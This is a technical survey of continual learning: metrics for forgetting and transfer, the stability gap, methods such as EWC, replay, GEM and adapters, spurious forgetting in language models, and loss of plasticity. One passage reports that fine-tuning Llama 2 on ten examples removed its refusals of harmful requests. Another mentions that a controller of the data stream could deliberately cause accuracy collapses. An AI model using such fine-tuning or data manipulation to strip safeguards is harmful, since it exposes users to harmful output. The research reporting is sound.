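Learner A's best score on task 1 was 0.92, which it reached after training on task 2. It therefore forgot 0.32 of task 1 and 0.08 of task 2, an average of 0.20, while its backward transfer was −0.19. The gap between the two measures is small here but can be larger. In an example from Chaudhry and colleagues, accuracy on the first task is 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 after each of four tasks. Forgetting is 0.3 because it is measured from the best score, 0.8, while backward transfer is −0.2 because it is measured from the first score, 0.7.

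The best earlier score can never be lower than the score just after training, so forgetting is at least as large as the loss in backward transfer. The two are equal only if every old task's score was highest when its own training ended. If a score rises from 0.70 just after training to 0.80 and then returns to 0.70, backward transfer is zero and forgetting is 0.10. Because test scores fluctuate by chance, the highest of many scores also tends to be too high, so a learner that has lost nothing can still show some forgetting.

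Not all papers that report "forgetting" use this definition, under which Learner A's forgetting is 0.20. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars, 2022) measures the drop from a task's score just after training on it, which gives 0.19. *Continual World* (Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021), a robotics benchmark, measures the same drop but includes the last task in the average. That task's forgetting is always zero because no training follows it, so the result falls to 0.13.

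Now take a learner B that scores 0.90, 0.80 and 0.64 just after training on the three tasks, and whose scores never change afterwards. Its average accuracy is also 0.78, and it forgets nothing. An identity that follows from the definitions shows how the two learners reach the same figure:

ACC = (mean of the diagonal) + ((T − 1)/T) · BWT.

For A this is 0.907 − 0.127, and for B it is 0.78 + 0. Learner A learns well and then forgets some of what it learned, while B keeps everything but learns less with each task.

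Chaudhry and colleagues call B's weakness intransigence. They train a reference model on the data of all tasks up to k together, measure its accuracy a*(k) on task k, and subtract the continual learner's score:

I(k) = a*(k) − R(k, k).

The reference is necessary because B's score of 0.64 might only reflect the difficulty of task 3. If the reference also scores 0.64, B's intransigence on task 3 is 0, but if the reference scores 0.95, B's intransigence is 0.31 and A's is 0.01. B's higher intransigence could arise because it protects its old weights too strictly or because its network has lost the ability to learn. Further experiments are needed to determine which.

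### What to compare the scores with

Most experiments include three reference points. Sequential fine-tuning (plain sequential training) shows how much forgetting a method needs to prevent. Joint training shows how well the same network could perform if it learned all the tasks together. Training a separate model for each task rules out forgetting, so comparing against it shows whether sharing one network is worthwhile.

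Lopez-Paz and Ranzato ran all three on 20 tasks of handwritten digits. Each task had 1,000 training images, all rotated by the same angle, which differed between tasks. Their method, GEM, stores some old examples and corrects any update that would raise the loss on them. The separate networks each had a twentieth of the hidden units. These are the results after five passes over each task.

| Rotated digits | Average accuracy | Backward transfer |
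|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 0.43 | −0.40 |
| EWC | 0.61 | −0.11 |
| Separate network per task | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| GEM | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| Joint training | 0.89 | not applicable |

EWC looks successful next to sequential fine-tuning, but twenty small networks did better, as small networks also did on task-incremental Split MNIST.

Sequential fine-tuning's average accuracy also fell with more training, from 0.53 after one pass per task to 0.43 after five. By the identity above, its mean score just after training on each task rose from about 0.61 to 0.81, so the network learned each task better but then forgot far more of it.

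Joint training provides a reference score that a continual learner can exceed, although researchers often call it an upper bound. With a single pass over the data, GEM scored 0.86 and joint training 0.83. Joint training can be an even weaker reference in reinforcement learning, as in the Continual World results below.

The choice of baseline matters most for forward transfer, where it can change whether the result is positive or negative. The table compares learner A's scores on tasks 2 and 3 with four baselines. All the baseline scores except the chance scores are invented.

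| Baseline | Baseline scores | Learner A's scores | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network, before the task | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.12, 0.16 | +0.04 |
| Pre-trained model, before the task | 0.12, 0.20 | 0.12, 0.16 | −0.02 |
| Separate model, after the task | 0.84, 0.92 | 0.88, 0.94 | +0.03 |
| Joint training, after the task | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.88, 0.94 | −0.04 |

The pre-trained baseline is the natural one for language models because they can often do part of a new task already. Measuring from chance would give a model credit for everything it learned in pre-training. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) adds a row 0 to the matrix for the base model before any update and measures forward transfer from there. The joint-training row is intransigence with the sign changed, and Chaudhry and colleagues describe negative intransigence as positive forward transfer. A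 claim of "positive forward transfer" therefore means little without knowing the baseline and whether the test came before or after training on the new task.

### The stability gap

All the measures so far use one round of testing per task. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato pointed out that an evaluator could add rows to the matrix by testing more often, even after every example. De Lange and colleagues did this and found that when a learner starts a new task, its accuracy on old tasks can collapse within a few updates and then largely recover before the task ends. They call this the stability gap, and the usual tests miss it.

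Their main experiments used replay, with every training batch holding equal numbers of new and stored images. After each update, they tested the network on up to 1,000 images from every task so far. For each old task they recorded the lowest accuracy since its training ended, and they averaged these minima into a measure called min-ACC. A second measure, worst-case accuracy, combines this with the accuracy on the current task k:

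WC-ACC = (1/k) · (current accuracy) + (1 − 1/k) · min-ACC.

On Split-MiniImagenet, which divides 100 classes of photographs into 20 tasks, the final average accuracy was 32.9% and worst-case accuracy was 4.1%. Min-ACC was 0.5%, which means the network had failed almost completely on nearly every old task at some point after learning it.

Split MNIST shows the effect of testing frequency more clearly than that benchmark, where min-ACC was only 3.6% even with a test every 1,000 updates. On Split MNIST, min-ACC was 91.3% with a test every 100 updates and 73.0% with a test after every update. The network trained for about 500 updates per task, so the drop lasted well under a fifth of that time.

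De Lange and colleagues then trained on three versions of MNIST, each rotated by a fixed angle from the last, and varied the angle to change how different the tasks were. When they increased it from 10 to 80 degrees, final average accuracy fell by 6.6 points, while min-ACC fell from 94.3% to 69.2%. Final accuracy therefore reflected little of the increase in temporary losses.

Their explanation starts from the two parts of each update under replay,

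g = α · g_new + (1 − α) · g_old,

where g_new is the gradient of the loss on new examples and g_old the gradient on stored ones. When a new task begins, the network has already fitted the stored examples, so g_old is close to zero and g_new decides the direction almost alone. The weights move, the loss on the old examples rises, and only then does g_old become large enough to pull them back. On this account replay partly works by relearning what the network has just lost. EWC has a similar weakness, because its penalty grows with the distance from the old weights and is zero at the first step. The explanation fits GEM less well. GEM's constraints should apply from the first update, yet its gap on Split MNIST was larger than that of replay, and De Lange and colleagues leave this partly open.

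The gap matters if the model answers users while it is learning. A team that updates a copy and releases it only after testing would never expose users to the collapse. For a robot or a trading system that learns in operation, a few bad minutes may do more harm than a slightly lower final score. De Lange and colleagues also warn that someone who controls the data stream could trigger such drops on purpose. Testing after every update takes a lot of computation, but they found that samples of 1,000 images gave nearly the same results as full test sets. A second machine can also run the tests on snapshots while training continues.

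### Learning curves in Continual World

In reinforcement learning, the speed of learning often matters as much as the final score, because every attempt takes time on a robot or in a simulator. Researchers therefore commonly measure transfer by comparing whole learning curves, according to the review *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

Continual World applies this to a simulated robot arm. Its main sequence has ten tasks, such as hammering a nail, closing a tap and pulling out a peg, and then repeats all ten in the same order. The arm gets one million steps of practice on each. Let AUC(i) be the average success rate during training on task i, which is the area under the learning curve, and let AUC_b(i) be the same figure for a network that trains on that task alone, from scratch. Forward transfer is

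FT(i) = (AUC(i) − AUC_b(i)) / (1 − AUC_b(i)).

The denominator is the room left for improvement. If the network trained from scratch averages 0.6 and the continual learner averages 0.7, the learner has gained 0.1 of a possible 0.4, so FT is 0.25. FT cannot exceed 1, but it can fall below −1 if the network trained from scratch already performs well.

Wołczyk and colleagues compared seven continual-learning methods with plain fine-tuning and joint training, using 20 runs each. The table shows a selection.

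| 20 robot tasks | Final success rate | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| L2 penalty on all weight changes | 0.43 | 0.02 | −0.71 |
| EWC | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.17 |
| PackNet | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Joint training, rewards rescaled | 0.65 | – | – |

The L2 penalty and EWC forgot almost nothing, but their forward transfer was negative, meaning they learned new tasks more slowly than a network trained from scratch. Fine-tuning forgot nearly everything, yet it learned new tasks faster than a network trained from scratch. PackNet, which reserves part of the network for each task and then freezes it, avoided both problems. It also beat joint training, perhaps because tasks with different reward scales compete when a network learns them together. The benchmark's setup helped PackNet somewhat, since the method is given the number of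 tasks in advance and is told when each task changes.

Wołczyk and colleagues also estimated how much transfer a good learner should achieve. They measured transfer between every pair of tasks and, for each task in the sequence, took the best value from any earlier task. These values averaged 0.46, more than twice what any method achieved. Transfer fell in the second half of the sequence, from 0.32 to 0.08 for fine-tuning and from 0.21 to 0.17 for PackNet, although it should have risen because every task there was a repeat.

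### The DARPA measures

Continual World uses one robot arm and one measure of success. Systems were harder to compare in the Lifelong Learning Machines programme, which DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, began in 2018. Its five teams worked in different domains, which were household robots, drones, driving, exploration and the strategy game StarCraft II. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (Baker, New and colleagues, 2023) describes five measures that apply to all of their systems. Each system alternated between blocks of learning and testing, with its weights frozen during the tests. A "single-task expert" is a system trained on only one task.

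| Measure | Calculation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Performance maintenance | Later test scores on a task minus the score after its most recent training | 0 |
| Forward transfer | Score on a task not yet learned, after learning another, divided by the score before | 1 |
| Backward transfer | Score on a known task, after learning another, divided by the score before | 1 |
| Relative performance | Total score during training divided by the expert's total | 1 |
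| Sample efficiency | Ratio of peak score to the expert's peak, times the expert's practice needed to reach its peak divided by the learner's | 1 |

A system passes a measure if its score is above the threshold. Of 18 system configurations, 13 passed forward transfer and only 3 passed performance maintenance. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds are strict, since any average loss counts as failure on maintenance.

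Ratios make tasks with different scoring systems comparable, but they exaggerate changes from a low starting point. Learner A's score on task 3 rose from 0.10 to 0.16 before it had trained on that task, which is a difference of 0.06 and a ratio of 1.6. The driving system's forward transfer of about 10 may be inflated in this way. Baker and colleagues encountered scores near zero, which make the ratio extremely large, and offer (a − b)/(a + b) as a more stable alternative. Sample efficiency can also mislead, because a system that reaches 90% of the expert's peak with half the practice scores 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, although it never becomes as good as the expert.

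An experiment on the driving system shows why the programme kept all five metrics. In a test where tasks returned in short blocks, the team cut the component that protects old weights to a tenth of its normal strength. Average performance maintenance rose from −2.7 to 0.3, though this change fell just short of statistical significance. Relative performance rose from 1.57 to 2.07, while sample efficiency fell from 7.1 to 3.2. The surprising gain in retention probably came about because strong protection had been preserving half-learned skills, which interfered when the task came back.

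Baker and colleagues also tried and dropped a sixth measure, performance recovery. It measured how much practice a system needed to regain its old score after a drop, and whether that amount shrank over the system's lifetime. Some systems never regained their old scores, and in the others noise made it hard to tell when they had. The stability gap suggests recovery is worth measuring, but so far recovery has been easier to measure in image classifiers than in agents.

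### Choosing a measure

Someone who runs a system usually has a narrower question than "how well does it learn continually?", and the question determines the measure.

| Practical question | Measure |
|---|---|
| How good is the system now on everything it has met? | Average accuracy, weighted by use |
| Did the last update break something that worked? | Forgetting for each task, from its best past score |
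| Could it fail while it is updating? | Lowest accuracy, with frequent tests |
| Can it still learn as well as a new model? | Intransigence, or performance relative to a single-task expert |
| Will its experience save practice on the next task? | Area between learning curves |
| Is one shared model better than several? | Average accuracy against separate models of the same total size |

If data arrive without separate tasks, an evaluator can test the model on each new batch before training on it (prequential evaluation). For agents built on language models, *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) defines gain as the difference between an agent's reward with and without its accumulated experience. None of these measures is reliable from a single run, partly because the order of the tasks can change the results.

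The task weighting in the first row of the table can by itself determine which learner scores higher. Learners A and B have the same average accuracy when all three tasks are equally common. If 70% of requests concern task 1 and the rest are split evenly, A answers 68% correctly and B answers 85%. If task 3 has the 70% share instead, A answers 87% correctly and B answers 70%.

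## Forgetting and the methods against it

Psychologists studied forgetting in neural networks before it became an engineering problem. McCloskey and Cohen (1989) trained a small network on the 17 single-digit addition problems that contain a one, such as 1 + 1 and 9 + 1, until it answered all of them correctly. They then trained it on the 17 problems that contain a two, testing it on both sets after every training trial. The network learned the second set easily, but after a single trial on it could no longer answer the first. Its performance worsened even on 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which belong to both sets.

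McCloskey and Cohen's second experiment compared a network with people. In a 1959 memory study, volunteers had learned a list of word pairs and then a second list that paired the same first words with new ones. After the same amount of practice on the second list, people still remembered about half of the first list, while the network retained almost none of it. McCloskey and Cohen tried more hidden units, other learning rates, longer training on the first list and freezing some of the weights, but none of these helped enough. When they trained the network on both lists together, it learned both.

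Ratcliff (1990) found the same problem in models of recognition memory, which must tell studied items from new ones. A single trial with new material caused a significant loss of the old, and adding hidden units did not reduce it. The networks also got worse at telling studied items from new ones as they learned more, while people get better. Lack of capacity was probably not the cause, since training on old and new material together worked and larger networks did not help.

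### Why new learning damages old

Most weights in a network contribute to many answers. Gradient descent on new data changes any weight if doing so lowers the new loss, regardless of what else that weight affects.

A model with two weights is enough to show forgetting. Suppose task A has the loss (w₁ − 1)² and task B has the loss (w₁ + w₂ − 3)², and the model has learned A and starts training on B at (w₁, w₂) = (1, 0). The gradient of B's loss is the same for both weights, so gradient descent raises them equally until they add up to 3, at (2, 1). B's loss is now 0, but A's has risen from 0 to 1. If training on B changes only w₂, the model instead ends at (1, 2), where both losses are 0.

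If B's loss is instead (w₁ − 3)², the two tasks need different values of the same weight, so no setting solves both. Weighting the two losses equally gives w₁ = 2, with a loss of 1 on each task. A better training method cannot remove this conflict. Someone has to decide which task matters more, or give the network extra weights and a way to tell the tasks apart.

### Elastic weight consolidation

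EWC tries to find the weights that need protection. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, derived it from Bayes' rule. For weights θ and data from two tasks,

log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) − log p(B).

The first term on the right is the loss on B with its sign reversed, and the second contains everything the learner knows from A. That second term is too complicated to compute exactly, so EWC replaces it with a bell curve centred on θ*, the weights at the end of task A, and treats each weight separately. The learner then minimises

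L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)².

The penalty acts like a spring on each weight. Its stiffness Fᵢ comes from the Fisher information, which uses ordinary gradients to estimate how sharply task A's loss rises when weight i moves. The constant λ sets how much the old task counts.

In the two-weight example, A's loss has a curvature of 2 in w₁ and 0 in w₂. With those values as F and λ = 1, the penalty is (w₁ − 1)², which is exactly A's loss, so the learner finds (1, 2). A uniform penalty, (w₁ − 1)² + w₂², would also penalize changes to w₂, which does not affect A's loss. The learner would stop near (1.67, 0.67), with a loss of 0.44 on each task.

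Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same contrast on Permuted MNIST. Plain training forgot the first permutation, and a uniform penalty preserved more of it but kept the network from learning the second properly. EWC preserved the first and still learned the second. Kirkpatrick and colleagues also trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, with each game contributing at most 1 point, for performance at or above human level, to a total score. Plain training stayed below 1 in total. Agents trained with EWC learned several games but scored lower than ten separate networks.

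Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) stores only two extra numbers per weight, and its running time grows linearly with the number of weights and examples. Its weakness is its estimate of each weight's importance, which it bases on the Fisher information. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested this estimate by adding noise to a network that played the game Breakout, restricting the noise to changes the estimate rated as harmless. If the estimate had been accurate, the score would not have changed, but it fell as much as it did under noise that merely avoided the important weights. They concluded that EWC is overconfident about which weights are unimportant.

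Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting on permuted and rotated digits, though the network learns new tasks slightly less well. EWC has done badly on other tests, including class-incremental Split MNIST. Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models*, trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on seven tasks from TRACE, a benchmark that ranges from meeting summaries to code completion. EWC averaged 22.7, compared with 36.5 for plain sequential training. They attribute EWC's low score to poor estimates of the Fisher information in language models. They were testing EWC as a rival to their own method, so they may not have tuned it as carefully, but its scores of 1 or lower on three of the seven tasks suggest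 a bigger problem than slightly wrong settings.

### Distillation from the old model

Another approach lets the weights move as long as the old answers stay the same. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, did this without any old data. Before training on a new task, they ran the old network on the new task's images and recorded the probabilities it gave to the old classes. Next they added output units for the new classes and trained those alone. Finally they trained the whole network on the new labels plus λ times a second loss,

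L_old = −Σᵢ y′ᵢ log ŷ′ᵢ,

where y is a recorded probability and ŷ the current one. The prime marks a softening step, which takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. Two probabilities in the ratio 81 to 1 are then in the ratio 9 to 1, so the smaller ones count for more.

Training takes only slightly longer than ordinary fine-tuning, but the new images have to reveal how the network behaves on the old task. Li and Hoiem taught a network that recognised scenes, such as kitchens and beaches, to recognise 200 species of birds. Accuracy on scenes fell by 8.4 points with fine-tuning, 3.8 with their method and 1.5 with joint training. When they taught handwritten digits to a network trained on photographs, accuracy on the old task fell by 7.3 points with their method, because digits are not representative of photographs. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised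 Learning* (2022) also links the method's benefit to visual similarity between the old and new tasks.

Li and Hoiem also tried a uniform penalty on weight changes and found that preserving outputs worked better. They suggest that many small changes in weights can add up to a large change in output. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) still uses the method, with a loss that differs from the one above only by a term that doesn't depend on the new weights. But in class-incremental learning, distillation alone has performed much worse than replay.

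### Replay and iCaRL

Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2016), in *iCaRL*, combined replay of stored images with distillation and a different way of classifying. When new classes arrive, iCaRL works as follows:

1. It pools the new images with the stored ones and records the network's current outputs for the old classes on all of them.
2. It trains the network to give the right labels for the new classes and to reproduce the recorded outputs for the old ones.
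3. If it has room for K images and has now seen t classes, it keeps K/t images of each. It picks them one at a time so that their average stays as close as possible to the average of the whole class, measured in the network's internal features.
4. To classify an image, it computes the average features of each class's stored images and chooses the class with the nearest average.

The last step solves a problem with ordinary output units. An output unit's weights fit the features the network had when it learned the class, so they become outdated when later training changes those features. iCaRL recomputes the averages from the stored images, so the averages change along with the features.

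Rebuffi and colleagues tested iCaRL on CIFAR-100 with enough memory to store 2,000 images, which was 20 per class once all 100 classes had arrived. The table shows accuracy averaged over all stages of training, with classes arriving two or ten at a time.

| CIFAR-100, % correct | Two at a time | Ten at a time |
|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 57.0 | 64.1 |
| Ordinary output units instead of nearest average | 36.6 | 59.3 |
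| No distillation | 57.6 | 59.9 |
| Ordinary output units, no distillation | 57.0 | 58.1 |
| Distillation, no stored images | 11.7 | 44.4 |

Most of the benefit comes from the stored images. Distillation helped when classes arrived ten at a time, but when they arrived two at a time and the network classified with its ordinary outputs, distillation lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 36.6%.

Keeping raw data for replay creates storage and privacy problems, and a fixed budget leaves fewer images for each class as the number of classes grows. GDumb, a deliberately simple method that trains a new network only on the stored examples, later raised doubts about how much the more elaborate forms of replay add. Results on language models are mixed. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, replay raised the average score of the small model GPT-2 from 5.9 to 7.6 on a test of newly invented concepts, but on TRACE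 the larger Llama model scored 33.4 with replay and 36.5 without it.

### Gradient constraints

GEM also stores old examples, but it uses them to check each update instead of training on them directly. At every step it computes the gradient g on the new data and a gradient gₖ on the stored examples of each earlier task k. If g · gₖ is zero or positive for every k, the step should not raise any old loss, and GEM takes it. Otherwise it uses the closest vector g̃ that passes the test:

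minimise ‖g̃ − g‖² subject to g̃ · gₖ ≥ 0 for every earlier task k.

With a single old task, this means subtracting the part of g that conflicts with g_old:

g̃ = g − [(g · g_old) / (g_old · g_old)] g_old.

In the first two-weight example, with a step size of 0.01, GEM leaves the first step unchanged because A's gradient at (1, 0) is zero. That step moves the weights to (1.04, 0.04). After that, the two tasks' gradients conflict in w₁, so GEM removes the w₁ component of each update and changes only w₂, ending at (1.04, 1.96). A's loss is 0.0016 instead of 1. In the second example, where both tasks depend only on w₁, removing that component leaves no update, and learning stops at w₁ = 1.04. This result almost entirely favors the old task, whereas the equal penalty produced a compromise.

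GEM's constraints still allow losses on old tasks to fall, so learning a new task can improve performance on old ones. On Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's rotated digits, GEM matched joint training. However, it must compute a separate gradient for every old task at every step and solve a small optimisation problem whenever gradients conflict, so each update gets slower as tasks accumulate. Later methods reduce this computation by storing a few protected directions and removing them from each update. One of these methods helped a language model only slightly in the experiments on spurious forgetting described below.

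### Separate parameters for each task

A system can rule out forgetting by never changing a weight that an old task uses. The output for task k is then f(x; θ_shared, θₖ), where the shared weights are frozen and only θₖ is new. In the simplest case the tasks share nothing, as with the separate small networks in the earlier experiments, but then no task can benefit from another.

Li and Hoiem tested a version of network expansion that shares more weights between tasks. They added 1,024 units to each of the top three layers of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, then froze the old weights and trained the new ones on birds. The network kept its 57.0% accuracy on ImageNet and reached 54.0% on birds. Learning without Forgetting reached 57.7% on birds, but its accuracy on ImageNet dropped to 54.7%. Expanding the network this way also makes its size grow with the square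 of the number of tasks.

PackNet avoids that growth by dividing a network of fixed size among the tasks, and it performed best of the methods compared on Continual World's robot tasks. However, it can run out of free weights, and like most methods of this kind, it requires the current task to be identified. Freezing also prevents later learning from improving performance on earlier tasks.

### Prompts and adapters on a frozen model

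Large pretrained models greatly reduced the number of separate parameters each task needs, because every task can rely mostly on the same frozen model. *Learning to Prompt for Continual Learning* (2021) introduced L2P, which applies this idea to a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of vectors. L2P adds a few trainable vectors, called a prompt, to that sequence. It keeps a pool of prompts, each with a trainable key kᵢ.

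*Continual Adaptation of Vision Transformers for Federated Learning* (2023) describes how it chooses among them. The frozen model first turns the image x into a query vector q(x), and L2P scores each prompt by the cosine similarity

sᵢ = q(x) · kᵢ / (‖q(x)‖ ‖kᵢ‖).

The system inserts the N prompts with the highest scores and runs the model on the longer sequence. Training adjusts the prompts to improve classification and moves the keys of the chosen prompts closer to the query. Similar images therefore tend to use the same prompts, and the system needs no task label.

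L2P clearly beat earlier methods on several class-incremental and domain-incremental benchmarks without storing any old examples. *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* (2025) reports that L2P's successor, DualPrompt, reduced forgetting further by replacing the single prompt pool with one general prompt for all tasks and a set of specialised prompts.

Prompt-based methods owe much of their accuracy to the pretrained model, but its features also limit how well they can do. When Li and Hoiem froze their scene-recognition network and trained only new layers on top, it identified 22.5% of the birds correctly, compared with 34.8% for Learning without Forgetting, which could change the features. Prompt-based methods also have to pass each image through the model twice, once to compute the query and once to produce the answer.

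Language models more often use adapters. The most common kind, LoRA, freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two much smaller trainable matrices, giving W + AB. Training a separate adapter for each task leaves the earlier adapters intact, but tasks that share one adapter can interfere just as they would in the full model. Liu and colleagues trained Llama with LoRA on summarisation and on code completion. The two tasks relied on largely different weights when each had its own copy of the model, but the overlap grew when one copy was trained on both tasks in turn.

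### Lost, or present but out of reach

A learner that scores low on an old task may still retain some of what it learned. The oldest way to check is to measure how fast it relearns the task. Hermann Ebbinghaus did this with his own memory in 1885. If he first needed 20 repetitions to learn a list and later needed 5 to relearn it, the saving was 1 − 5/20, or 75%, even if he could recall none of the list before relearning it. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, note that early neural networks showed similar savings, and that training on unrelated material sometimes restored forgotten associations.

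Linear probes test the same thing without retraining the network. The experimenter freezes the network's weights and trains a new linear classifier on its internal features, using examples from the old task. If the probe does well, the features still separate the old classes and the output layer is at fault. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, call a loss in the network's own accuracy shallow forgetting and a loss in the probe's accuracy deep forgetting. Across three image datasets, very small replay buffers prevented most deep forgetting. Shallow forgetting shrank much more slowly as the buffer grew, and the gap between the two closed only when the network replayed nearly all the old data.

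Their explanation is that a few stored images can preserve the features but cannot determine the boundary between classes, because many boundaries classify the stored images perfectly and most of those are wrong for the remaining images. This fits iCaRL's results, where replacing the ordinary output units improved accuracy without any extra images. Pretrained networks showed almost no deep forgetting, which helps explain why frozen models succeed. However, a probe can overstate what a network remembers, because good general features may separate classes that the network never learned. The fair comparison is with a probe on the same network before it trained on the task.

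Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested whether a language model still holds facts it appears to have forgotten. They trained a model on statements about 100,000 invented people, then taught it to answer questions about them. When they next trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. They then retrained the model briefly on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Even when they did this after all the training on new people, the model answered 96% of the test questions correctly. The retraining questions did not contain the tested facts, so the model must have kept them.

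Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model had lost "task alignment", the ability to apply what it knows to a particular kind of question. They then tried several methods on the same problem. All versions in the table learned about the new people almost perfectly.

| Method | Accuracy on old questions, % |
|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 11.2 |
| EWC | 13.5 |
| Removing a harmful direction from each gradient | 13.3 |
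| Replay of examples the model generated itself | 18.9 |
| Freezing the lowest layers and stopping early | 44.2 |
| Replay of 20% of the old data | 76.9 |

Removing one direction did little to prevent forgetting because the harmful direction varied from run to run. Freezing layers worked better because much of the early damage began in the lowest layers, but freezing more layers made the model slower to learn about new people.

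The experiment's design makes this kind of forgetting somewhat more likely. The model learned the facts in its first training and the question format only afterwards, so the format was more recent and probably more fragile. But Zheng and colleagues found similar behaviour in an ordinary chat model. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on ten examples that changed its identity cut its rate of refusing harmful requests from 100% to 0%, and training on ten refusals restored the rate to about 99%.

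Palit and colleagues found that a model can partly recover forgotten facts without retraining on the old data. They trained a model on two groups of invented people, A and B. The possible answers to questions about them, such as cities and employers, were split into two halves, one for each group. They then trained the model on new people whose answers all came from B's half. Recall of A's facts collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new people, and then slowly declined. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall only declined slowly.

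To find the cause, they split the change in the model's output scores for each old fact a into two parts,

zₐ(t) − zₐ(0) = c(t) + vₐ(t),

where c is the average change for all of A's facts about the same attribute and v is the rest. Early in training, the quickest way to reduce the loss is to favour B's half of the answers for every question. This produces a large c, which hides A's facts without mixing them up. Later the shift gets in the way of telling the new people apart, because the network rescales its internal vectors to a fixed length and a large common part leaves little room for anything else. Training then reduces it. When Palit and colleagues subtracted c, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline due to v remained.

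The two-weight example shows this on a small scale. Moving from (1, 0) to (2, 1) added 1 to both weights, so their difference is still 1, the value that task A needed. The weights still contain that information, but A's loss doesn't reflect it because it depends only on w₁.

In OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, recall of old facts recovered by itself when the new facts were arbitrary, but not when the model learned the makers of real products. A product's type partly predicts its maker's type, so the common shift stayed useful and training never removed it. In both cases, Palit and colleagues restored recall of most of the old facts by removing the single strongest direction from each weight matrix's update. Removing a random direction had no effect. This result comes from one small model, but it shows that facts can remain in the weights even after a lasting loss of recall.

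### When a system should forget

Reducing forgetting is of little use if the system has learned nothing. In *Combating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Domain Adaptation via Knowledge Recasting*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on four areas of mathematics in turn, attaching to each problem a description of a general procedure for solving it. This reduced forgetting from 42.4 points to 7.1. The model's final average was 25.1%, well above the 20.0% from plain sequential training but below its 26.3% before any of this training. A Llama model clearly benefited from the same method, rising from 8.7% to 22.8%.

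A system should also forget some old answers. If B in the second two-weight example is a correction to A, such as a new price for the same product, the right value of w₁ becomes 3. Plain gradient descent reaches this value, an equal penalty stops at 2, and GEM stops at 1.04, so stronger protection gives a worse answer.

Replay is the easiest of these methods to correct, because a person can find the outdated examples in the store and remove or relabel them. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) keeps an importance value for each weight rather than a list of facts that can be edited, and one weight may help encode both outdated and current facts. Distillation trains the new model to reproduce the old model's outputs, including its mistakes.

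If someone asks a company to remove their records from a model, the model must do more than stop answering questions about them. Zheng and colleagues' model answered only about a tenth of the old questions correctly, yet nearly all the facts remained recoverable. A company could use their recovery test to check a deletion by briefly retraining the model on similar records, then seeing whether it answers questions about the deleted ones better than a model that was never trained on them. Passing would not prove that the information is gone, since another method might still recover it.

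The company also has to delete any copies that the learning method made, such as the images iCaRL stores. Separate parameters make deletion simpler. If only one adapter was trained on the records, deleting it removes their influence, unless the company also used the adapter's outputs to train something else. If the shared model was trained on the records, the most certain remedy is to retrain it without them.

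## Loss of the ability to learn

Long training can also cause loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn anything new. This differs from forgetting, and a network could have either problem without the other. After a long sequence of tasks, one network might still answer every old question correctly, but further training would barely change its outputs. Replay would not help this network because it has forgotten nothing. Another network might keep all its plasticity, learning each task as well as a brand-new network would, but forget each one once the next begins. An engineer could build this second network by resetting every weight to a random value before each task.

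Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, define plasticity by a test. Start from a network's current weights θ, draw a new problem at random, train for a fixed number of steps and record the final loss ℓ(θ*). Then

P(θ) = b − E[ℓ(θ*)],

where E averages over many such problems and b is the loss of a trivial answer, such as always predicting the average. The change by time t is P(θₜ) − P(θ₀), which is negative if the network has lost plasticity. Since θ₀ stands for the random initial weights, the definition compares the trained network with a new one.

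This definition concerns how well a network fits the examples it trains on. Liu and Mou (2026) call this trainability in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* and distinguish it from generalisability, the ability to learn patterns that also hold for unseen examples. A network that memorises its new examples can remain trainable while its accuracy on unseen ones falls.

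### Three long experiments

The best-known evidence comes from Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024). They paired up the 1,000 classes of ImageNet to make thousands of small tasks, such as telling cats from houses. For each task, they trained the network with 250 passes over 1,200 small images and then tested it on 200 others. The tasks do not get harder over time, so a fall in accuracy means the network is learning less well.

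On early tasks, the network reached up to 88% accuracy. By the 2,000th task, its accuracy at every step size tested was close to or below that of a linear network, which has no hidden layers. The output weights were reset at the start of each task, so the damage was in the earlier layers.

Dohare and colleagues tested an 18-layer residual network, a standard image classifier in which some connections skip layers, on CIFAR-100. The network started with five classes and received five more at a time. It kept training on all the old classes, so forgetting had little effect on the results. Accuracy would fall anyway as the number of classes grew, so they compared the network at each stage with one trained from scratch on the same classes. The network with earlier training was more accurate up to 40 classes but then fell behind. With all 100 classes, its accuracy was 5% lower than that of the network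 trained from scratch.

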